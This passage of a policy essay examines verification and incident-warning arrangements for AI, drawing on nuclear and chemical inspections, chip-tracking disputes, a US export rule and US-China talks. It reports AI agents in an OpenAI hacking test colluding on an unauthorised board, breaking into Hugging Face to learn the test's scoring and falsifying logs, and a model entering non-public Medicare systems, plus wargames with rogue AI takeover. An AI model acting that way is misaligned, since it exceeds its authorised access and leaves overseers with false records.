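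In June 2025 the IAEA declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites shortly afterwards, and the United States joined in. Iran then accused the inspectors of helping its enemies. Shafaq News' *Iran bars IAEA chief over alleged leaks to Israel* (2025) quotes an adviser to the speaker of Iran's parliament as claiming that the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, had given Israel the names of Iranian nuclear scientists and that inspectors had spied on nuclear sites. Iran's allegation is disputed, and nothing comparable to the American admissions over Iraq supports it.

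Iran also accused Grossi of giving the strikes political cover, according to the energy newsletter MEES. The order of events is undisputed, but it does not show that the IAEA meant to help Israel. An inspection body has to report any breach it finds, even if another state may use the report to justify an attack.

On 2 July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending inspectors' access until the security of the nuclear sites was guaranteed (Stockdale, *Iran orders suspension of cooperation with UN nuclear agency*, 2025). War broke out again on 28 February 2026, and attackers hit nuclear sites once more. That September, Iran's state broadcaster reported the government's argument that nobody could expect normal inspections under continuous attack (Press TV, *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression*, 2026).

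By November 2026 the IAEA had lost track of much of Iran's nuclear programme. It last estimated Iran's stock in June 2025, at 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, according to Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran*. The agency did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared that month. ABC Color's *El OIEA pide a Irán cooperación* (2026) reported Grossi as saying he could not tell where the uranium was or what had happened to it.

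Iran's case raises a problem for MAIM, since Hendrycks and colleagues want states to keep the threat of sabotage while letting rivals inspect. The strikes on Iran damaged its plants but ended most inspections, which were the outside world's best source of information about what survived. A state whose AI project suffered a similar attack would have good reason to move its remaining chips and saved weights to secret sites, and weights are much easier to move than uranium. Iran's stated fear of attack may not be its only reason for keeping inspectors out, however, as it may also want to hide material.

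### Inspections that protect the host's secrets

Other agreements have let inspectors in while limiting what they can learn. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997 and has 193 member states, covers private chemical plants as well as military sites. A member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site on the other's territory. Without safeguards, a state could use such a visit to look around an aircraft factory that had nothing to do with chemical weapons.

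The negotiators dealt with this through managed access. The inspectors and the host negotiate on the spot over what the inspectors may see, and the host can protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion in another way. The table lists some of the measures that the Convention permits, with possible equivalents for AI that no treaty has tried:

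| What the host may do | What inspectors can still check | Possible equivalent at a data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Remove papers and log off computers | Whether the equipment suits the declared work | Hide code and weights while inspectors count chips |
| Limit chemical tests to the presence or absence of listed substances | Whether a banned chemical is there | Report only whether a training run exceeded the limit |
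| Let inspectors choose a set number of buildings | A sample that the host cannot predict | Let inspectors choose some of the server halls |

Inspections can deter cheating even when inspectors may enter only some of a site's buildings. Suppose a site has 20 buildings and inspectors may enter any eight. If one building hides banned work, they have a 40% chance of finding it. If two do, they have about a 65% chance of finding at least one.

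Managed access has never been tested in a challenge inspection, its hardest case, because no member requested one in the Convention's first 25 years. Ordinary inspections have not stopped every violation. Wasil and colleagues note that Syria used chemical weapons and failed to comply with inspections, and lost some of its rights as a member as a result.

Nuclear inspectors accept similar limits. Under New START, a 2011 treaty between the United States and Russia, they counted the warheads on a missile while covers hid the warheads' shape. Between 1996 and 2002, the two countries and the IAEA worked on a detector that would measure plutonium out of sight and show inspectors only a red or green light. They never used it in a treaty. With both that detector and FlexHEG, the host must be sure that the device leaks nothing, and the inspectors must be sure that nobody has rigged its result.

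*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how well verification has worked for treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Russian arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. The strongest widely used verification system for each kind of agreement has had no known major failure and has detected every known attempt at a serious violation. But there were at most a few such attempts. If there were three, a system that caught only half of all cheats would still have had a one in eight chance of catching them all. The record also leaves out any violations that nobody discovered.

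Weaker inspection systems have failed. IAEA inspectors at first concentrated on sites that states had declared, and Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons before 1991 despite their visits. Governments responded by giving the agency greater powers to investigate undeclared sites. Inspectors still depend on tips from national intelligence agencies to find such sites, so an inspection body cannot protect its independence simply by refusing all contact with them.

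Baker is cautiously optimistic that verifying rules on large AI training runs would be no harder than tasks nuclear inspectors have already managed. This depends on engineers developing secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data, and on governments starting with a limited system they can expand quickly. The strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections for intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

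Baker also argues that states could tolerate disclosing where their data centres are, since nearly all states disclose their nuclear energy sites and the two superpowers disclosed their nuclear weapon bases. The strikes on Iran have weakened this argument. Each superpower could retaliate if the other attacked a listed base, whereas Iran could not deter attacks on its declared sites. Before listing its data centres, a weaker state might therefore want a promise that they won't be attacked. India and Pakistan set a precedent in 1988, when they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear sites and to exchange lists of them every January.

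Even well-designed inspections depend on political relations. Wasil and colleagues describe how Russia halted New START inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation the following year, citing Western support for Ukraine. Russia and the United States both said they would keep to the treaty's warhead limits. Satellites could still watch missile silos, and neither side could expand its arsenal much in a short time. An AI halt would be more fragile, because inspectors might be the only ones able to see how chips were being used, and a banned training run could be completed in a few months without them.

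### When a warning helps an attacker

States could also exchange warnings without allowing inspections of their sites. But a warning that describes a weakness can help an attacker, as a Chinese rule on software flaws shows. These flaws, called vulnerabilities, can let outsiders break into a computer system until the software's maker fixes them.

Since September 2021, China has required companies doing business there to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering them. Researchers may not publish a flaw before a repair is available unless they coordinate with the maker and the ministry. As a result, the state usually learns about flaws while attackers can still exploit them. In December 2021, officials enforced the rule by suspending a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business, which had not told them about a serious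 flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software.

*Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) traced how reports could reach China's intelligence services, which the rule does not mention. The ministry must share reports with the police ministry and the national cyberattack response centre. That centre passes data to partner organisations, including the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, one of the country's main intelligence services. Cary told the news site The Record that this is like requiring American companies to report flaws to a civilian cybersecurity agency, then telling the CIA and the National Security Agency to work with that agency on its database.

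A short head start can be enough for an intelligence service to use a flaw before it is repaired. Cary and Del Rosso cite a finding that makers took about nine days to repair a reported flaw in 2018 and 2019. If a service received a report two days after the maker did, it would have about a week to use the flaw.

Cary and Del Rosso have shown that a route to the intelligence services exists, but not that any particular flaw reported under the 2021 rule travelled along it and ended up in an attack. The evidence for that is indirect:

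- Fewer public warnings: a national database published a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems each year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. This may be partly because it waited for repairs, but Cary and Del Rosso suspect that some makers never received the reports.
- More attacks using unknown flaws: Microsoft noticed an increase in such attacks by Chinese groups and considered the rule a likely cause, though it had less than a year of data.
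- Earlier behaviour: in 2017 the security company Recorded Future found signs that the Ministry of State Security had delayed publishing serious flaws so that its hackers could use them.
- Leaked files: chat records from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, mention a request to the police ministry for flaws found at a hacking contest, according to Insurance Journal (2025). A researcher who studied the records concluded that the contest probably supplied the ministry with flaws.

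USCC's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), from a commission that advises the US Congress, states more definitely that the Ministry of State Security exploits flaws submitted to the government. The ministry also has a scheme in which 151 companies agree to supply it with flaws. Cary and Del Rosso calculate from the scheme's membership rules that these companies must provide at least 1,955 flaws a year, including at least 141 critical ones. The calculation does not show how many flaws the companies actually delivered.

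The rule may also help defenders. Cary and Del Rosso accept that if Chinese security companies can see the reports, they can learn to recognise attacks before a fix is ready. Other states also keep software flaws for their own use. In 2017 hackers built the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals, on a tool stolen from the US National Security Agency.

The same problem could affect any agreement that requires states to warn each other about AI incidents. A state could first warn only the developers who need to fix the flaw, or tell governments what had happened but withhold the method until the flaw was fixed. Governments would then know less in the first few days, when they might need the details to protect their own systems.

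### A channel that gave neither side power over the other

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed almost twelve hours to receive and decode a letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The following June, the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, and the hotline opened in August 1963. It began as a pair of teleprinters. Each side sent encrypted text in its own language over a cable that ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link in reserve. Written messages gave leaders time to translate accurately and to think before they answered.

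The United States and the Soviet Union first used the hotline in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, in what Israel said was a mistake, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson told Moscow over the hotline that the aircraft were going to investigate. Without that message, the Soviet Union might have concluded that the United States was entering the war.

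The hotline could not ensure that messages were true. When the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, President Carter protested over the hotline and then publicly dismissed the Soviet explanation as false. But the false reply gave Moscow no new way to harm the United States. Each side chose what to reveal, and neither had to act on the messages it received or let anyone into its territory. This may be one reason the hotline outlasted the Soviet Union, with satellite and computer links gradually replacing the old equipment.

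In 1971 the two governments also promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. States would want a similar warning if one of them lost control of an AI system. Under the 1971 agreement, a state would report what had happened to a weapon without explaining how it worked, so the notice would reveal far less to an attacker than a report of an unrepaired software flaw.

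Messages alone cannot prove that a state is keeping a promise, and they cannot shut down an AI system. A hotline is therefore most useful in a multipolar conflict, where each side may misread what the others are doing. It would help much less with a gradual loss of control, which involves no sudden event to report.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Unlike missiles and uranium, a model's weights can be copied, so when a company deletes them in front of inspectors, a copy may survive elsewhere. Large training runs still need big data centres, but Baker's optimism applies only to AI development that depends on thousands of specialised chips, and it assumes that developers cannot get around the rules with ordinary chips.

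Private companies also hold many of the important secrets. Chemical companies have accepted inspections, but their production methods rarely affect the balance of power between states. Governments may protect AI companies more strongly. According to Wasil and colleagues, the United States rejected a proposed way of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because of concerns about proprietary information. The Convention still has no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme while party to it until defectors exposed the programme.

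Companies would probably also be the first to notice that an AI system had escaped control. A hotline between presidents can carry a warning only after someone has told the president, and a company might delay the report to protect its reputation. Governments could require companies to report quickly, as China does with software flaws. But officials might share the reports with an intelligence service that wanted to use the reported weaknesses in its own attacks.

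The greatest difference is that a warning about AI may concern a system that no state controls. Johnson's message in 1967 was useful because he commanded the aircraft and could say what they would do. A government that has lost control of an AI system cannot promise that the system will stop. A rival that receives the warning, perhaps through the incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026, would have to decide whether the accident was real or an excuse for a cyberattack. To defend itself, the rival might need to know how the system works and which flaws it exploits, which the sender would be reluctant to reveal. The AI system might also read or forge the messages, so the governments would need a channel that avoids computers the system could reach.

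## Chip controls and AI incidents since 2025

Conflicts over shutdown, monitoring and secrecy have already appeared in disputes over AI chips and in accidents at an American AI company. None of these events was an AI takeover, but they show how governments and companies behave when they suspect a hidden shutdown switch or when an AI system breaks into someone else's computers. No group of states has yet used a joint shutdown power, so these cases cannot show how one would perform in an emergency.

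### China's summons of Nvidia

In May 2025, members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify the location of advanced AI chips sold abroad. On 31 July, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors, or hidden means of access, in its H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with American export limits. The US government had blocked the chip's sale to China in April, then said in July that it would allow sales again.

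The regulator cited the calls in Congress for chip tracking, and claims by American AI experts that Nvidia already had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. It published no technical evidence with the summons. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely.

Five days later Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published a blog post called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025). He was responding both to Beijing and to Americans who wanted a way to disable exported chips. Reber argued that a built-in switch would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile states could exploit, and that it would damage trust in American technology. As a warning, he cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip that gave the US government built-in access and that researchers found had serious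 flaws.

Reber also rejected the comparison with a lost phone, which Hendrycks and colleagues had used to explain operating licences. A phone's owner chooses to turn on remote locking and controls it. An operating licence must give that control to someone else, because a government needs a shutdown power mainly for machines whose owners refuse to stop. Better engineering might reduce Reber's worry about hackers, but it would not address Beijing's worry that the authorised key-holder would be American.

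The suspicion also served China's goal of having its companies buy Chinese chips, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it was sincere. The dispute has since moved to the more powerful H200. According to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026), Beijing resisted American efforts to bring the H200 back to China, then let a few companies buy limited numbers. The research firm TrendForce projected that foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market would fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026.

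That fall weakens any plan to stop dangerous AI through American hardware. A shutdown switch found only in foreign chips would reach about a fifth of the AI servers sold in China in 2026, and a smaller share in later years if Chinese companies keep moving to domestic chips. If suspicion of hidden switches speeds up that move, proposing a switch would reduce the share of servers it could stop.

### The Chip Security Act

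The Chip Security Act has outlasted the H20 dispute. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), written by a self-described layperson, examines the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on every covered chip sent abroad, so that officials can reliably verify whether someone has diverted it illegally. The department could choose among several methods, including inspections at the buyer's site and signals that reveal a chip's location. The passages Rehman quotes do not require a way to switch chips off.

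Rehman's main objection is that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, which a company could anticipate. If inspectors visited once a year on a known date, a company whose chips were missing would need to borrow replacements for only one day. If there were instead a 5% chance of an unannounced visit each week, a company whose chips were missing for a year would have a 93% chance of at least one visit in that time.

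The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, gave to MIT Technology Review. Foster recalled Nvidia's representatives responding "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions. They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

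On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to run a program called Fleet Intelligence. With it, American officials who audit a company could check where its processors are. The Chinese regulator had objected to both tracking and remote shutdown in July 2025. The new requirement makes Nvidia's earlier assurances less useful to a Chinese buyer, because a company's policy can change with its government's demands. It does not show that the H20 had a backdoor, and tracking software that customers know about is very different from a secret switch.

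The Act was close to becoming law in early December. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to include it in the final version of the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, as it has every year for half a century.

The same package includes two other measures. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell line for at least 18 months, and the Match Act would press American allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. The tracking rule on its own is a measure against smuggling, but combining it with these restrictions supports the Chinese view that tracking is part of an effort to hold China back.

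### From where a chip is to who uses it

Location tracking has a large gap because a Chinese company can rent chips over the internet while they stay in a Malaysian data centre. On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued a rule to close that gap.

The rule requires an American licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters, or a parent company, in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers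 it handles. This is roughly 760 H100s, at about 15,800 units each. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.

The rule also covers chips already installed. A data centre that later starts serving such customers above the limit needs a licence, and centres that were doing so before the rule took effect on 19 November have 90 days to get one. Chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand need a licence in most cases, because BIS sees a high risk of diversion there. BIS will accept public comments until 19 January 2027, so details may change.

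Applying the limit requires knowing who the customers are. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that BIS expects chip exporters to keep records of how each foreign data centre checks its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them. If a centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the exporter must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before going ahead. The Associated Press, in ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026), reports that overseas data centres serving companies from these countries must identify their end users.

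The BIS threshold is high compared with the one in the draft halt agreement by Scher and colleagues, which covers clusters of more than 16 H100s. At the speed assumed for that draft, 760 H100s would take about 15 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft's limit for a training run, so a renter could train a model the draft would ban without reaching the BIS threshold. A company might also stay under the threshold by renting 500 H100s from each of three unconnected operators.

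The identity checks affect many more customers than the limit does. A data centre operator cannot tell whether its Chinese-owned customers together exceed the limit until it has asked every large customer, and probably many small ones, who owns them. As with the shrinking limits in the draft agreement, monitoring expands from machines to people. Here the information helps one government enforce its rule, and many of the customers live in countries that had no part in writing it.

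### How Beijing received the rule

BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions, and emphasised that the United States wants the world to adopt its technology for legitimate commercial purposes. China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persists.

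Both descriptions have some basis in fact. American officials had evidence that companies were evading the controls. They suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in Southeast Asia, of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and Singapore had investigated it over possible false declarations about servers. Malaysia's trade ministry said it would not allow anyone to use the country to get around export controls. On the other side, the law firm Morrison Foerster describes American chip controls since 2022 as part of a geopolitical effort to limit Chinese companies' access to the computing power they need for leading AI models, for civilian as well as military purposes.

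The joint chip design that Aarne and Petrie suggest would help with any Chinese fear of a flaw in the mechanism, but it would not remove Beijing's objection to the November rule. The rule's purpose is to deny China computing power, so better technology cannot settle the conflict. Beijing would object even if Chinese officials could read every record.

Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told the South China Morning Post that Beijing would retaliate against new controls by restricting exports of rare earths and related equipment. China supplies much of the world's rare earths, which chipmakers and other manufacturers need. Each side can already withhold something the other needs, and adding a shutdown switch to the chips would let one side do so faster.

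The rule is weak evidence about whether China would accept shared controls on AI, because nobody offered to share this one with China. It does show that by 2026 the most developed system for finding out who uses advanced chips belonged to the United States and was used to restrict China. Negotiators who later propose a neutral chip register would have to persuade Beijing that it is different from the American system.

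### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The chip disputes involve suspicions about what a rival might do. In July 2026 AI agents actually broke into a company's systems, and their developer took days to discover it. Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents, which ran on OpenAI models, were taking part in a test of their hacking skills. The main dates come from *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), which OpenAI published, and from press coverage of it:

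| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents running on OpenAI models attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face tells the public about the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents probably carried it out, and moves to contain them |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused part of its training for two weeks |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside research groups publish reports |

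METR, a nonprofit that studies the abilities and risks of AI agents, was one of the outside groups. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack, and their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test's scoring worked. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, cites a Reuters report that the agents also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

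OpenAI learned of its own agents' role nine days after the attack began and four days after the victim had told the public. A faster hotline between governments would not have shortened that delay. If American law had required companies to report such an incident within 48 hours of discovering it, the period China's 2021 rule on software flaws allows, OpenAI's deadline would have been 22 July, eleven days after the attack began. Only better monitoring inside the company could have produced an earlier warning.

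The falsified logs show why that monitoring is hard, since a company that relies on its agents' own records may get a false account. The incident was a small real-world version of the deception in *AI 2027*, but the agents were pursuing a test score, not power, and OpenAI moved to contain them as soon as it understood what had happened. It shows that AI agents can cooperate and conceal things without instructions to do so, but it provides little evidence about whether a more capable system could resist a shutdown.

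The disclosure followed roughly the sequence that would reconcile secrecy with openness. The public first learned that an attack had happened, and detailed accounts came about six weeks after it began. By then outside researchers had examined the agents' messages, so readers did not have to rely entirely on OpenAI's account. The delay was tolerable because Hugging Face could report the attack on its own and the incident was not spreading. If other companies had been running the same kind of agent, six weeks would have been a long time for them to wait for an explanation.

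If the agents had broken into a Chinese platform, investigators there would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders covering their tracks, which is how a state-backed hacking campaign looks. The best evidence that the break-in was an accident was the agents' own messages, which OpenAI held. To prove that no government had ordered the attack, the United States would have had to show Chinese officials the inner workings of an advanced American AI system under test, a new form of the transparency-security tradeoff.

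### The Australian Medicare case

In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of the statistics service of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Australian government did not receive a report of the access until September, at least two months later.

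Security did not require this silence. A private notice to the agency that ran the portal would not have helped attackers, and the agency could have looked for the weakness and repaired it. A public account of the method could have waited. In the terms used earlier, this was a conflict of design, and a legal duty to tell the affected organisation promptly would largely remove it. That duty would help only once the developer noticed the access. If OpenAI discovered it only in September, it could not have reported it in June, and the remedy would again be closer monitoring of the agents.

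The harm appears to have been small, and Australia is a close ally of the United States. A rival government would have less reason to be patient if it found that an American model had been inside one of its health systems months earlier. It could reasonably ask why nobody had told it and whether OpenAI's assurance about patient records was reliable, and it could not check that assurance without access to the company's files.

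The case also matters for gradual loss of control. Nobody seized anything, and the event was minor enough for a company to treat it as an internal problem. A country that wanted to track how often AI systems gain access they should not have would need records of such events, which companies are unlikely to volunteer consistently.

### A channel that does not yet work

In May 2024, at talks on AI safety in Geneva, Chinese officials tied progress to the removal of American chip controls, according to former Biden administration officials. On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the American side kept chip controls out of these talks and that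 Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal.

Later that week Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to the Associated Press report *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), published by ABC News. They also agreed to hold a regular dialogue about AI. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred term for the technology, while China's foreign ministry called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

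In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described a direct channel for either side to alert the other to serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. In mid-November VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the channel was not operational and that communication still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Public statements had not specified who would staff the channel, which incidents would count, or what either government should do after an alert.

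The chip rule came out on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* suggested that it might affect the first AI safety dialogue, which officials expected to hold around the summit. The leaders' meeting went ahead cordially. China's account called for closer coordination on AI risks and for keeping the technology under human control, and did not mention chips. But The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* said the two sides had agreed in principle to explore the incident mechanism and that its scope and operation were still unclear, a weaker description than Bessent had given nine days earlier.

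After the summit, Bessent also announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the agreement on military AI does not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

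The promise concerns behaviour, like the agreements that Vaynman and Volpe recommend for technologies that are too hard to inspect. It exposes no secrets because nobody checks whether it is kept. An officer might keep it by approving every strike, yet still leave the judgement to the AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

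The talks continued despite the chip dispute, which suggests that trade pressure does not necessarily destroy cooperation on safety. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the two governments could agree on. If he is right, the talks may be stalled for reasons that have little to do with any single export rule.

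### What a warning would have to say

Analysts disagree about which events should trigger a notice. Triolo's likely trigger is an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another think tank, expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks. Applied to the two OpenAI cases, these ideas give different answers:

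| Possible trigger | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access in either country | Yes | No, because the portal was Australian |
| Serious physical or economic harm | Doubtful | No sign of it |
| Accident during AI research | Yes | Yes |

A low threshold would have produced a notice in the Hugging Face case, but it might also produce a steady flow of notices, each revealing to the rival something about what American or Chinese agents can do and how their developers test them. A high threshold would protect more secrets but exclude early accidents from which both sides could learn. Christopher LaRoche pointed out in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries lack shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

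Triolo argued that before the two governments could agree on when to tell each other about serious incidents, they would also need laws requiring their own companies to report them. The two cases support him, since in each the affected country's government had received no warning to pass on.

Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in times of tension, but that its durability depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information. A company that expects its reports to reach a rival's intelligence service will report as little as it can, and China's 2021 rule on software flaws gives this fear some basis. But a government may not believe a notice that has no detail. Chan suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive.

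In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI could have given a limited first notice on 20 July. It could have told the American government, which could have told Beijing, that the intruders were probably AI agents from a test and that the company was containing them, along with when the attack began and which systems it had reached. None of this would have shown anyone how to repeat the attack. But the notice would have relied on the company's first impressions of agents that had falsified their logs, and a suspicious government would have had to wait until late August for an outside investigation.

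## Which preparations help in every scenario

The first warning about an AI incident may be wrong about its cause, and governments may have to act on it within hours or days. Researchers have run exercises to see what people ask for in this situation. The participants' requests are a first list of preparations worth making before anyone knows which catastrophe is coming.

### What officials asked for in a simulated attack

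In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe an exercise they ran at RAND, in which participants play senior American officials advising the president. In the first half, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones, and water and power systems across the United States and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, a week later, the officials learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories.

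RAND ran this two-hour exercise four times, beginning in spring 2025, with 50 participants in total. Seventeen were current or former government officials, seven of them senior, and 33 were analysts from RAND and other organisations. Only the fourth group was all officials, and nine of the twelve people in the third were junior analysts.

In every group, the advice depended on who participants thought had launched the attack:

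| Suspected attacker | Response that participants favoured | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and prepare to block Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| A rogue AI system | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Necessary partner |

A government can't easily mobilise against China near Taiwan while asking China for close cooperation, so a wrong guess about the cause could rule out the right response. Participants therefore looked for steps that made sense regardless. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

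All four groups also wanted a way to shut down selected machines instead of everything, backup systems for critical services, and a back channel to China that the two governments had set up beforehand. One group pointed out that a rogue AI would probably have broken into ordinary communications, so officials would need a separate secure network. Two groups raised security and civil rights concerns about building shutdown switches into large numbers of products.

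The exercise shows what participants wanted, but not whether it would have worked. Nobody played China, so the exercise could not test whether Beijing would answer the back channel or believe the message. RAND also chose a scenario about a rogue AI system, so participants were likely to ask for protection against one. The dependence on attribution is a stronger finding because it appeared in all four groups, including the one made up entirely of officials. Smith and colleagues plan further runs in which participants may already have some of the requested tools.

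RAND has since expanded the series to 52 runs across nine scenarios, according to Girven, who works on it. In another *Infinite Potential* report, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) describe ten exercises in which 119 participants faced a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) covers sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. But we can learn little about a gradual loss of control from an exercise that opens with a crisis.

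### What players did when they had years to prepare

A strategy game called Intelligence Rising covers a longer period. Two teams play governments, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies. In each turn, which represents two years, a team chooses two policy actions and divides up its research effort. It can keep these choices secret. A facilitator decides what happens, partly by rolling dice. The most advanced technology in the game is AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

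*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players, and at least 39 included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. When one did, the facilitator could ask each party privately whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a large research effort chose to cheat. Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events. In quite a few games, the trailing side attacked the leading side to stop it from finishing.

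In almost every game, facilitators explicitly offered teams the chance to delay releasing their most advanced AI because of safety concerns. No team took it, although many players knew about the risks and some worked on them professionally. Games often went better when players paused earlier, before anyone had reached human-level AI, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues say such caution is perhaps less realistic.

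These results are better evidence of what might tempt decision-makers than of how likely each outcome is. The three facilitators designed the game, ran it and helped write the study, and they had written records for only 17 of the 43 games. They built the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act. Most players were young, well educated and from Europe or North America, so the Chinese team's behaviour mainly shows how such people imagine China would act. The game also has a last turn, which discourages patience because a team that waits may never see the benefit. Real governments have no last turn, but a leader facing an election or a rival's deadline may act as if there were one.

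### Building the brakes first

If restraint is hardest at the last moment, governments need to prepare a way to stop AI development even before they know whether they will use it. Carlsmith calls this "building the brakes". He argues that anyone who accepts that humanity might have to slow AI development to survive, but prepares no way to do so, is in effect planning to die in that case. Some preparations, such as putting chips that count their own operations into data centres, also take years.

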